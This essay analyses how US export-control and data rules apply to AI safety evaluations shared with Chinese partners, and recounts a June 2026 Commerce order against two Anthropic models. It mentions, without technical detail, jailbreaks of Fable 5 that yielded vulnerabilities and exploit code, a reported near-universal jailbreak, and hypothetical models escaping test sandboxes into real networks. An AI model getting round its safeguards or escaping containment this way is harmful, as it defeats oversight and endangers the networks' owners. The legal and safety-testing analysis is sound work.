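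A prompt that stops a model from refusing is probably not intrusion software in itself, but the model's answer might contain technology for making intrusion software. The definition of intrusion software describes protective countermeasures as techniques that ensure the safe execution of code, such as sandboxing. A model's training to refuse harmful requests doesn't fit that description well, and a prompt in ordinary English is hard to call "software".

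The test program needs a separate check against a neighbouring entry, 4D004, which covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver intrusion software. A program built to assemble attacks and launch them automatically is closer to this entry than one that passes commands between any model and any test network, which looks like a general tool. BIS's definition of "specially designed" excludes some general-purpose software, but only if documents from the time of its development show that the developers had no particular listed use in mind, so a laboratory should keep its design notes.

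4E001.a and 4E001.c don't apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". BIS defines vulnerability disclosure as reporting a vulnerability to, or analysing it with, people or organisations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response is the exchange of necessary information about a security incident with those responsible for dealing with it.

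If the model finds an unpatched flaw in a router, the laboratory can explain it to the manufacturer without a licence under these entries, even if the manufacturer is Chinese. It can't rely on the disclosure exclusion to send the same explanation to a university colleague in Shanghai who has no part in the repair. If a model escaped its test and broke into a real company's network in China, the incident exclusion would let the laboratory give the company's response team the information it needed.

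A note to the exclusion preserves the authorities' right to check compliance, so the laboratory should record whom it told and why. Outside the exclusion, a sender normally needs a licence to send this technology to China, because BIS controls it for national security reasons and China is on its list of controlled countries. Licence exception ACE covers some cybersecurity items, but its terms are strict for China and depend on the recipient.

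ECCN 5E002 includes technology for developing or using tools that defeat encryption to recover keys or readable text. If an evaluation requires a model to build such a tool, the unpublished design may fall within the entry. A model's private report on how well a commercial product implements its encryption may also fall within it, given the note on evaluation results.

### Pathogens, toxins and chemicals

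The same distinction between a fact and the means of making something applies to biological tests. ECCN 1C351 lists dangerous human and animal pathogens and toxins, and ECCN 1E001 controls technology for developing or producing them. ECCN 1C350 lists chemicals that can serve as ingredients for chemical weapons, and other entries cover the technology and plants for producing those chemicals. Technology for producing a listed pathogen or toxin needs a licence for every foreign destination, not just China. According to BIS, the Shield, an interagency group that the State Department chairs, reviews most such applications.

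A question about a pathogen usually falls outside these entries because the answer is normally in textbooks or journals, which makes it published information. The answer also tends to be too general for the entries to cover. For example, knowing which cells a virus infects helps a student understand the disease, but it isn't peculiarly responsible for anyone's ability to produce the virus.

Suppose a contractor draws on their own laboratory work to write out the growth conditions, yields and purification steps for a listed toxin, so that graders can mark a model's answers against them. This protocol may need a licence, even if the question it accompanies is harmless, because it is unpublished information for producing a listed item.

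Troubleshooting questions, which describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, fall between these cases. The question may reveal little, while the answer key may contain practical knowledge that no journal has published. The key therefore needs its own classification, as do any expert comments explaining why one published protocol works and another doesn't.

The model's answers need checking too. The EAR define technology by its content, regardless of author, so a protocol that a model wrote can be technology. BIS warned in 2025 that models could supply "protocols and troubleshooting information" that would help non-experts make such weapons. If the model only repeats published steps, those steps remain outside the EAR. If it works out a correct solution to an unpublished problem, that solution may be subject to the EAR. Telling the two apart can require a specialist.

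### Nuclear technology

A different agency, the Department of Energy, regulates the sharing of most nuclear know-how. Its rules at 10 CFR part 810 cover unclassified technology and assistance for foreign nuclear activities such as running reactors, enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. China isn't among the destinations with a general authorisation, so a sender needs the department's specific approval for anything the rules cover.

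Part 810 excludes publicly available information and the results of fundamental research. The exclusion covers a multiple-choice question about how a reactor works, but not an expert's unpublished notes on correcting a fault in an enrichment plant, even if the expert wrote them only to grade a chatbot. The rules also cover assistance, which can include training and advice, so a US specialist who talks a Chinese team through the chatbot's mistakes may need approval even if no documents are sent. Some nuclear weapon information is Restricted Data, and secrecy law applies to it regardless of what the export rules allow.

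### How makers of hazard benchmarks have screened their questions

Li, Pan, Gopal and colleagues (2024) faced these problems in *The WMDP Benchmark*, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They wanted to measure knowledge that could help someone build weapons without publishing that knowledge, so they asked about neighbouring topics, earlier steps and individual components of the dangerous material, on the theory that a model that knows these probably knows the rest. They also removed sensitive questions before release, and said they chose this design partly to avoid export-controlled information.

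Export controls can matter even for a public benchmark, because its questions circulate among authors, contractors and reviewers before release. The ITAR and the nuclear rules also have their own tests for what counts as public information.

Screening also leaves behind rejected questions. A benchmark team may need a licence to send some of them to a Chinese co-author, even if the public dataset in the same folder is entirely unrestricted.

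Götting, Medeiros, Sanders and colleagues (2025) kept the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, out of general release. This allows harder and more realistic questions than a public set could safely include. But anyone who wants to share such a set with a laboratory in China has to classify it and check the recipient, whereas a Chinese laboratory can simply download WMDP.

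The WMDP approach is legally easier for a joint project, but the restricted approach probably measures more. Two teams could also share a public set, each keep a private one, and compare only the scores, but then they could not check each other's private questions.

### Personal and genomic records

A dataset classified as EAR99 can still be illegal to send to China because it contains sensitive data about Americans. The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR part 202, has applied since April 2025. It restricts transactions that give China, or people and organisations tied to it, access to large amounts of such data. The rule ordinarily covers transactions with Chinese universities and companies.

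The rule sets a separate threshold for each kind of data, counted over twelve months:

| Data about Americans | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other data of this biological kind, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as names with account or device numbers | 100,000 people |

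The rule covers data even after the holder has anonymised or encrypted it, so a test of a medical model that uses the genomes of 150 American patients exceeds the threshold even if their names are removed. The rule sets no minimum for certain government-related data, such as precise locations around listed sensitive sites.

The rule also treats types of deals differently. It prohibits data brokerage, which includes selling data or licensing access to it. It allows vendor, employment and investment agreements for most data if the parties meet federal security requirements, but prohibits them where they give access to bulk genomic data. A free exchange between two universities may fall outside the rule because it isn't a commercial transaction. A laboratory that pays a Shanghai company to label patient records can't make that argument. Work under a US government grant is exempt in either case.

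Most AI evaluations do not come near these numbers. The most likely exceptions are medical and biological test sets, and transcripts from agents that worked inside a company's real systems. In those cases, the laboratory could replace the records with invented ones before the test, which would also make the results easier to publish.

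## Checking the recipient: deemed exports, listed institutions and help by US persons

After classifying its material, a laboratory still has to check who will receive it. It may need a licence to show the material to a colleague who is a foreign citizen, even in its own building.

### How the deemed-export rule works

Sections 734.13 and 734.15 contain the rule. A laboratory in the United States can apply it in six steps:

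1. Is the material subject to the EAR? Published material isn't. Neither is information that a university releases by instruction in a catalogue course or its teaching laboratory.
2. Is it technology or source code? The rule doesn't cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs.
3. Is the recipient a foreign person? US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders) and "protected individuals", such as refugees, are exempt.
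4. Does a release take place, through an inspection, a conversation or a written exchange?
5. Which country counts? BIS uses the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.
6. Would sending the same material to that country need a licence? If it wouldn't, the release doesn't need one either.

Object code is probably exempt because people who read source code learn how a program works, while people who only run the compiled version mostly learn what it does. The exemption helps evaluation teams less than it might, because they write much of their test software in Python and usually share it as source code. It also applies only inside the United States, so emailing a compiled program to Shanghai is an ordinary export.

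The fourth step depends on what the person learns. A visitor who walks past a screen of scrolling logs probably hasn't received technology, but one who helps debug the test probably has. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* similarly distinguishes access alone to laboratory equipment, which doesn't necessarily count, from instruction in operating or repairing it, which may.

The fifth step can help some Chinese citizens. If a researcher from Shanghai has since become a permanent resident of Canada, a release to her in Boston counts as an export to Canada, regardless of where she was born.

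### A student, a visiting scholar and a workshop

Suppose a Chinese doctoral student on a student visa joins the Boston team that ran the network test. She can read the published protocol like anyone else. She can also read the private transcripts in which the model guesses passwords, because they are EAR99 and sending them to an ordinary recipient in China normally needs no licence. If the transcripts of a sandbox escape contain technology under 4E001.c and the team has decided to keep them private, the team needs a licence before she opens them. If she gets a green card, the deemed export rule no longer applies to her.

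To apply for that licence, BIS asks for a letter explaining exactly what the person will see and do, and a résumé that covers education, jobs and any military service. It warns that "for research purposes" is not a sufficient description of the use. Under its standard conditions, the licence lasts two years, the employer releases only what the person needs, and the person certifies in writing that they understand the terms. BIS wrote these guidelines for employers, so they may not fit a student exactly.

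A visiting scholar raises the same nationality issues, plus the issue of the scholar's employer, which is usually still an institution in China. If BIS has listed that institution and the scholar is in Boston on its behalf, the institution is arguably the real recipient, and even EAR99 transcripts may need a licence. The host should ask who pays the scholar and who will get the results. If the scholar takes a laptop with the transcripts on it home to China, that is an actual export.

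Moving the meeting to Singapore doesn't avoid the rule. If the Boston team takes its private transcripts to an invitation-only workshop there, it exports them to Singapore. Showing them to a Chinese participant is a "deemed reexport" to China under section 734.14, and generally needs a licence if sending them to China would. Showing them to a Singaporean participant involves no second export. If the Chinese participant takes a copy home, that is an ordinary reexport. If the team planned this from the start, BIS treats the original trip as an export to China.

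BIS's definition of "deemed re-export" covers only releases outside the United States. Stony Brook University uses the term more loosely, for any case in which one foreign researcher passes controlled technology to another of a different nationality. Under BIS's rules, if the Chinese student in Boston explains the transcripts to an Indian colleague there, that is a deemed export to India.

The organisers could avoid most of this by opening the workshop to the interested public and letting participants pass on what they hear, because the material would then count as published. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore and, according to Morrison Foerster, for related software and technology. It hardly affects such a meeting, because transcripts of a network test aren't chip technology.

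These are the general rules, and a specific order can be stricter. In June 2026, one barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

### United States v. Roth

J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison partly for giving two of his graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, access to technical data from a US Air Force project. He was working on the project with Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company that had a contract to develop plasma devices for controlling the flight of drones. In 2006 he also took project data to China on a lecture trip, although a university export-control officer had warned him about it.

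Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy, wire fraud and violating the Arms Export Control Act, which authorises the ITAR, by exporting defence articles and services without a licence. A jury convicted him in 2008, and in 2009 the court sentenced him to four years in prison. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions in January 2011.

Although the research took place at a university, it wasn't fundamental research under the ITAR, because the Air Force was paying for it and had restricted foreign access to the data. The ITAR covered the data even though the devices were still experimental, because the regulations apply to technical data for developing a defence article as well as for building one.

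Roth also argued that he hadn't broken the law willfully. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the Munitions List. The officer's warning made it much easier to prove he knew he was breaking the law. An evaluation team that ignores similar advice from its own export office would also struggle to argue that it hadn't acted willfully.

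An EAR case would differ from Roth's mainly because many releases under the EAR need no licence. If Roth's data had been EAR99, he could probably have shown them to the Chinese student lawfully, whereas the ITAR have no such category of lightly controlled technical data.

The ITAR also treat nationality differently from the EAR. Boston College explains that the ITAR treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. Showing data to a French citizen who gave up Chinese citizenship twenty years ago is an export to France under the EAR, but to both France and China under the ITAR.

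The definition of export in *22 C.F.R. § 120.50* includes defence services for a foreign person, wherever the specialist performs them. The EAR, by contrast, mostly control items and restrict services only in narrower cases.

### Chinese AI institutes on the Entity List

The exclusions for open science matter so much mainly because of the Entity List. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* (section 744.11) requires a licence to the extent specified in the recipient's entry. The entries for the best-known Chinese AI institutes cover every item subject to the EAR, which includes EAR99 material but not published material.

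| Material from the network test | University that isn't listed | Listed AI institute |
|---|---|---|
| Published protocol and score | No licence | No licence |
| Draft paper and dataset, sent to a co-author for publication | No licence | No licence |
| Private transcripts of password guessing (EAR99) | Normally no licence | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |
| Private transcripts of a sandbox escape (4E001.c technology) | Licence needed | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |

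BIS listed Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large language models, and nine related companies on 16 January 2025. BIS said in the Federal Register (2025) that they advance China's military modernization through AI research. On 25 March 2025, it also listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), BIS accuses BAAI of acquiring and trying to acquire US items in support of military modernization, and of developing large AI models and chips for defence purposes.

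Both listings are presumably still in force in December 2026. They have no expiry date, and a committee of several government departments can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A sender should still check the current list, including aliases, before each transfer. For example, Zhipu also appears as Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology, and BAAI as Zhiyuan.

BAAI called the decision "without any factual basis" in a statement quoted by ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. According to *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), it also pointed out that its research is publicly accessible and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety. That doesn't really answer the accusation, since an institute can publish its research and also do defence work. But BIS published its conclusion without the evidence,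 so outsiders can't judge who is right. Either way, the listing applies to safety researchers at the institute.

BIS allows almost no licence exceptions for listed entities, and none that would help here. A licence is needed if the listed institute is the purchaser, an intermediate or ultimate recipient, or the end user, even if it isn't the addressee. Sending the transcripts to a professor at an unlisted university therefore still requires a licence if the professor also works at BAAI and wants them for a BAAI project.

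These rules have some odd results for evaluators:

- BAAI can send its unpublished test software to Boston without a US licence, but the Boston laboratory would need one to send the same file back.
- A laboratory that runs private test networks against a model on Zhipu's servers may need a licence, even if the networks are EAR99.
- The disclosure exclusion in 4E001 doesn't remove the Entity List requirement. If a model finds a flaw in a listed manufacturer's router, a private report detailed enough to count as technology may therefore need a licence.

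The third result is the most troubling, because the laboratory could still lawfully post the flaw online, where attackers could read it. A short warning that a problem exists probably doesn't count as technology, so the laboratory could at least send that while it asks for permission to send the details.

### Subsidiaries and the suspended affiliates rule

BIS lists entities by name, so unlisted subsidiaries of a listed company are not automatically covered. In September 2025 it issued a rule to change this. According to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the rule automatically extends the restrictions to any entity in which one or more listed entities own a combined stake of at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. If Zhipu owned 30 percent of a start-up and BAAI owned 25 percent, the start-up would be covered.

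BIS suspended that rule for a year on 10 November 2025, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Anyone running a joint project that will continue into 2027 should find out now who owns the Chinese partner, because the partner's status could change as soon as the suspension ends.

In the meantime, an unlisted party can still be restricted. Under section 744.11, BIS can send an exporter an is-informed letter about a particular party, for instance because it may be a front for a listed company. BIS can also list an address that presents a high risk of diversion, and the restrictions then apply to everyone who uses it. Zhipu and BAAI have offices in neighbouring buildings at No. 1 Zhongguancun East Road in Beijing. Other organisations there aren't restricted merely for sharing that street address,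 but a careful sender would ask more questions before dealing with one.

### Working with listed parties on standards

Section 734.10(b) lets US companies work on technical standards with anyone, including listed parties. It excludes technology or software released for a "standards-related activity" from the EAR on two conditions. The technology or software must be EAR99, controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or in one of a few encryption and space categories. The standard must already be published, or the participants must intend to publish it.

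Evaluation standards seem to fit the exclusion well. BIS defines a standard as a document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use", for products or related processes. A protocol for testing whether models can break into networks could meet that definition if it is meant for many laboratories to use. The exclusion also covers applying a standard and expressly includes conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product meets a standard. An American laboratory that tests a Zhipu model against a published standard could therefore have a good argument that it may share EAR99 details of that test with Zhipu.

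The exclusion covers some exchanges that the rules for published work don't, because only the standard has to be public. Participants could share private EAR99 transcripts to decide how the standard should count a successful break-in, without ever publishing them. The exclusion is stricter about content, however. Technology under 4E001.c doesn't qualify because it is controlled for national security reasons, so the sandbox-escape transcripts would have to stay out of the discussion.

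The definition doesn't require a formal standards body, so two laboratories writing a shared protocol might qualify. They would have a stronger case if they kept drafts, minutes and a publication plan. Labelling an exchange "standards work" is unlikely to be enough, since the release has to be for that activity. Swapping private test sets to compare model scores, for example, is hard to describe as writing a standard.

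### When an evaluation could count as "support"

Section 744.6 restricts what US persons do, even when they transfer no item subject to the EAR. US persons include citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. The Chinese doctoral student in Boston is therefore a US person under this section, though a foreign person under the deemed-export rule.

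The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* lists the activities that a US person may not support without a licence. They include developing or producing nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons, with some differences by country. For China, the restrictions also cover support for military-intelligence uses and users. "Support" includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist or benefit any of these.

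On its own, the phrase "may assist or benefit" could cover almost any service to a Chinese technology company, since improvements to a model may eventually help the army. The knowledge requirement narrows it considerably. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an evaluator can't avoid the rule by ignoring obvious signs, but a vague possibility isn't enough.

An American company might test a commercial chatbot for a developer in Shanghai, find that it explains how to produce a toxin, and tell the developer which answers to block. This isn't support unless the company knows of some link to a weapons programme, because the service benefits a chatbot business and makes the chatbot less useful to weapons makers.

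The answer probably stays the same if the developer is on the Entity List, although the evaluator would need a licence to send it any private item subject to the EAR. Being listed for helping military modernization doesn't make a company a military-intelligence user. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines such users as intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of the armed services or national guard, and names the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department as one. But an evaluator who has read why BIS listed the developer should ask who will use the model.

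If the developer replies that the Intelligence Bureau will use the model to analyse satellite images, a safety test that shows when the model misreads an image will help the Bureau to rely on it. The evaluator then knows that the service may benefit a military-intelligence user, and needs a licence that BIS would presumptively deny. The text has no exception for safety evaluations.

Publishing the results wouldn't remove the problem either. Section 744.6 expressly excludes published information and fundamental research only from its paragraph on advanced chips, and says this exclusion doesn't limit the general prohibitions. An ordinary paper that anyone can read is still very unlikely to count as support for a particular user, but a private contract to help the Bureau apply that paper could.

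BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending section 744.6 from military intelligence to other military users, military production and intelligence services generally, and clarifying what "support" means. The text in force in August 2026 didn't include this extension. If BIS adopted it, a safety evaluation for a Chinese developer with an ordinary army contract could also need a licence. BIS can already impose a licence requirement on an individual evaluator by notice if it thinks a particular activity could involve support for one of the existing prohibited uses or users.

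## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a notice of this kind to Anthropic, a leading American AI developer that makes the Claude models. Under the notice, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign person use its two newest models. The order lasted 18 days. It followed a report of a weakness in one model's safeguards, so it matters to anyone who tests safeguards professionally.

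### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

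The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter expressly included deemed exports, so it also covered foreigners inside the United States. It threatened criminal and civil penalties.

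Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter did not mention Fable 5.

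A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Under the terms described in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

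In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards). It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to work on a shared industry standard.

Commerce kept the right to reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for bringing the requirement back and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

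### Two accounts of the finding

In his first letter, Lutnick explained the order in little detail. Officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. Lutnick didn't mention the jailbreak in the letter.

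The administration gave a fuller account through the press. An official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a similar account, quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model.

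In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding from the start. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. The statement doesn't say whether officials had asked for a pause.

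The company later ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, cutting off Fable 5 did not deny a Chinese intelligence service any capability that this finding had shown.

This is good evidence about the reported finding, though it comes from the company with the most to lose, and weaker evidence about what other jailbreaks could unlock. The Stack reported that, four days before the shutdown, the head of red-teaming at Britain's AI Security Institute had described "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Officials had reason to worry about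 the next jailbreak, even if the reported one was minor.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor reported US concern that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would fit the letter's language about diversion better than the jailbreak does.

### How an is-informed letter works

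An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it, whereas an entry on the control list is public and binds every exporter. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS doesn't publish it. Kessler told the committee that such letters also don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

BIS had already sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about exports to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Three days after the order arrived, Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, discussed it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026). He explained that the letters usually concern particular customers and often come before a public rule. He found nothing new in the use of this kind of letter but called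 the breadth of this order unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay that analyses the letter after Bloomberg published it, confirms that Lutnick cited two authorities:

- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.
- Section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user or use in certain countries.

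Neither fits well. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries that includes China and Russia, whereas the letter also applied to people from other countries, such as a Canadian accountant in Toronto. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

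On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, on their reading, section 4817 requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. That may be a good answer if the order was an is-informed letter under section 744.22, but it is a weak one under section 4817 if the members read the statute correctly.

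Commerce could have used the control list instead. ECCN 4E091 was still on the list in June, though unenforced, but it covered model weights and not the use of a model. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place models above a stated technical threshold in 0Y521, a holding category on the list. Other developers would then know the threshold, whereas after the June letter they could only guess whether their own models exceeded it.

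### Is using a model an export?

When someone uses Fable 5, their prompt goes to a server and an answer comes back, but the model's weights stay on the server. The legal dispute is whether the developer has exported anything in that exchange or has only provided a service.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out its traditional position on remote use in three advisory opinions. BIS (2009) advised one company that providing computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider doesn't ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. In 2011, BIS concluded that cloud companies need no deemed-export licences for foreign IT administrators who maintain their systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013).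 BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to people who run a program on a US server without downloading it.

The opinions leave the government some room, however. In the 2014 opinion, BIS wrote that there is no export of software in such a case but that "there may be export of technology". Customers of the service BIS was considering sent in their own data and got it back processed, whereas users can learn things from a model that they didn't know, including how to build something on the control list.

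Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things that Commerce might have meant to control:

- The weights are the clearest case, since they are the actual technology. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only foreign employees who can get at them.
- An individual answer could be technology if it contains information necessary for, say, developing a controlled hacking tool.
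- Access as such is the hardest to defend. Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop dangerous answers, so that only a ban on all foreign use would do.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), the export attorney Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's side. Loveless notes that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. On this reading, the cautious course is to stop a possible deemed export first and settle the technical merits afterwards. This explains why officials would want the power to do so, but doesn't show that they have it.

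The Harvard essay argues that they probably don't. In 2016 BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The essay also argues that the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't seem to turn use into release. Commerce might point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it.

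The essay is less convincing when it suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. Millions of people could use Fable 5, but none of them could copy it or pass it on, so it hardly counted as published.

Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. The firm argues that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that authority. However, legislators sometimes spell out powers that an agency already has.

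On the whole, the critics have the stronger argument about access. The government's best argument concerns individual answers, but the letter didn't make it. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it "might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If using a chatbot isn't an export, an order that requires a licence for exports doesn't affect chatbot users. Anthropic had little chance to test that theory, because it had ninety minutes to decide and faced a threat of prosecution.

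One customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. The November rule on remote computing doesn't settle the question either, because it requires licences for chips and not for the use of a model.

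### Foreign staff and foreign testers

While the order lasted, a person's right to use either model depended on which model it was and on the person's immigration status and employer. The table follows the wording of the letters of 12 and 26 June.

| User | 12 to 25 June | 26 to 29 June |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer with a green card, either model | No licence | No licence |
| Anthropic engineer on a work visa, Mythos 5 | Licence needed | No licence |
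| The same engineer, Fable 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Foreign employee of a named US institution, Mythos 5 | Licence needed | No licence |
| Tester at an institute in London or Shanghai, either model | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The third row is odd because the second letter, read literally, let the engineer use the model with fewer safeguards but not the one with more. Rozenshtein had already warned that the order might keep out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

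The last row applies equally to a close ally and a rival. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. After 12 June its staff were treated like any other foreign persons, and President Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the ban also cut off cyber defenders from international partners.

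Withdrawing the order did not fully restore foreign access. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's international partners, although no licence requirement remained. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, the British institute got no pre-release access but similar American organisations did, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the June order influenced it. However, a developer that has once had to shut down its best models has a reason to be careful about foreign testers, even when no rule requires it.

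Foreign researchers can also use a model indirectly, through software that calls it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns companies to check for internal tools and automated agents that send requests to a controlled model. If the Boston laboratory's test program used Fable 5 to grade transcripts from other models, the Chinese doctoral student might have used a controlled model without knowing it by running the program. A laboratory with foreign staff therefore needs a record of every model its test software calls, including the graders.

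### Reports and transcripts

The letter required a licence for "the Mythos or Fable models" and, according to the Harvard essay, didn't refer to individual outputs. Its wording therefore didn't cover the reports, scores and transcripts that testers already had.

Those documents stayed under the ordinary rules, so the Boston laboratory could still have published its score for Fable 5, and could have sent private transcripts to Shanghai on the same terms as before 12 June. But it couldn't have given the Shanghai team a login to repeat the test.

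That reading is fairly safe but not certain. Mayer Brown interprets the order more narrowly, as an attempt by BIS to address the models' offensive outputs rather than to claim authority over AI models in general. If the outputs were the concern, a transcript that records working attack code is very close to what the government wanted to keep from foreigners. A future letter could name outputs as well as models, and many stored transcripts would then immediately need a licence.

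The case is harder if a US tester runs prompts for a colleague in Shanghai and sends back the replies. The tester is the only user, and the letter didn't cover replies. But if the colleague chooses each prompt and reads each reply, the tester does little more than pass messages, and Commerce could plausibly have called the arrangement a transfer. The question hardly came up, because Anthropic had switched the models off, but it could have come up at one of the named institutions after 26 June.

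### Reporting a jailbreak after June

Nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic has since started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. How far it takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do.
2. How many different offensive tasks it works for.
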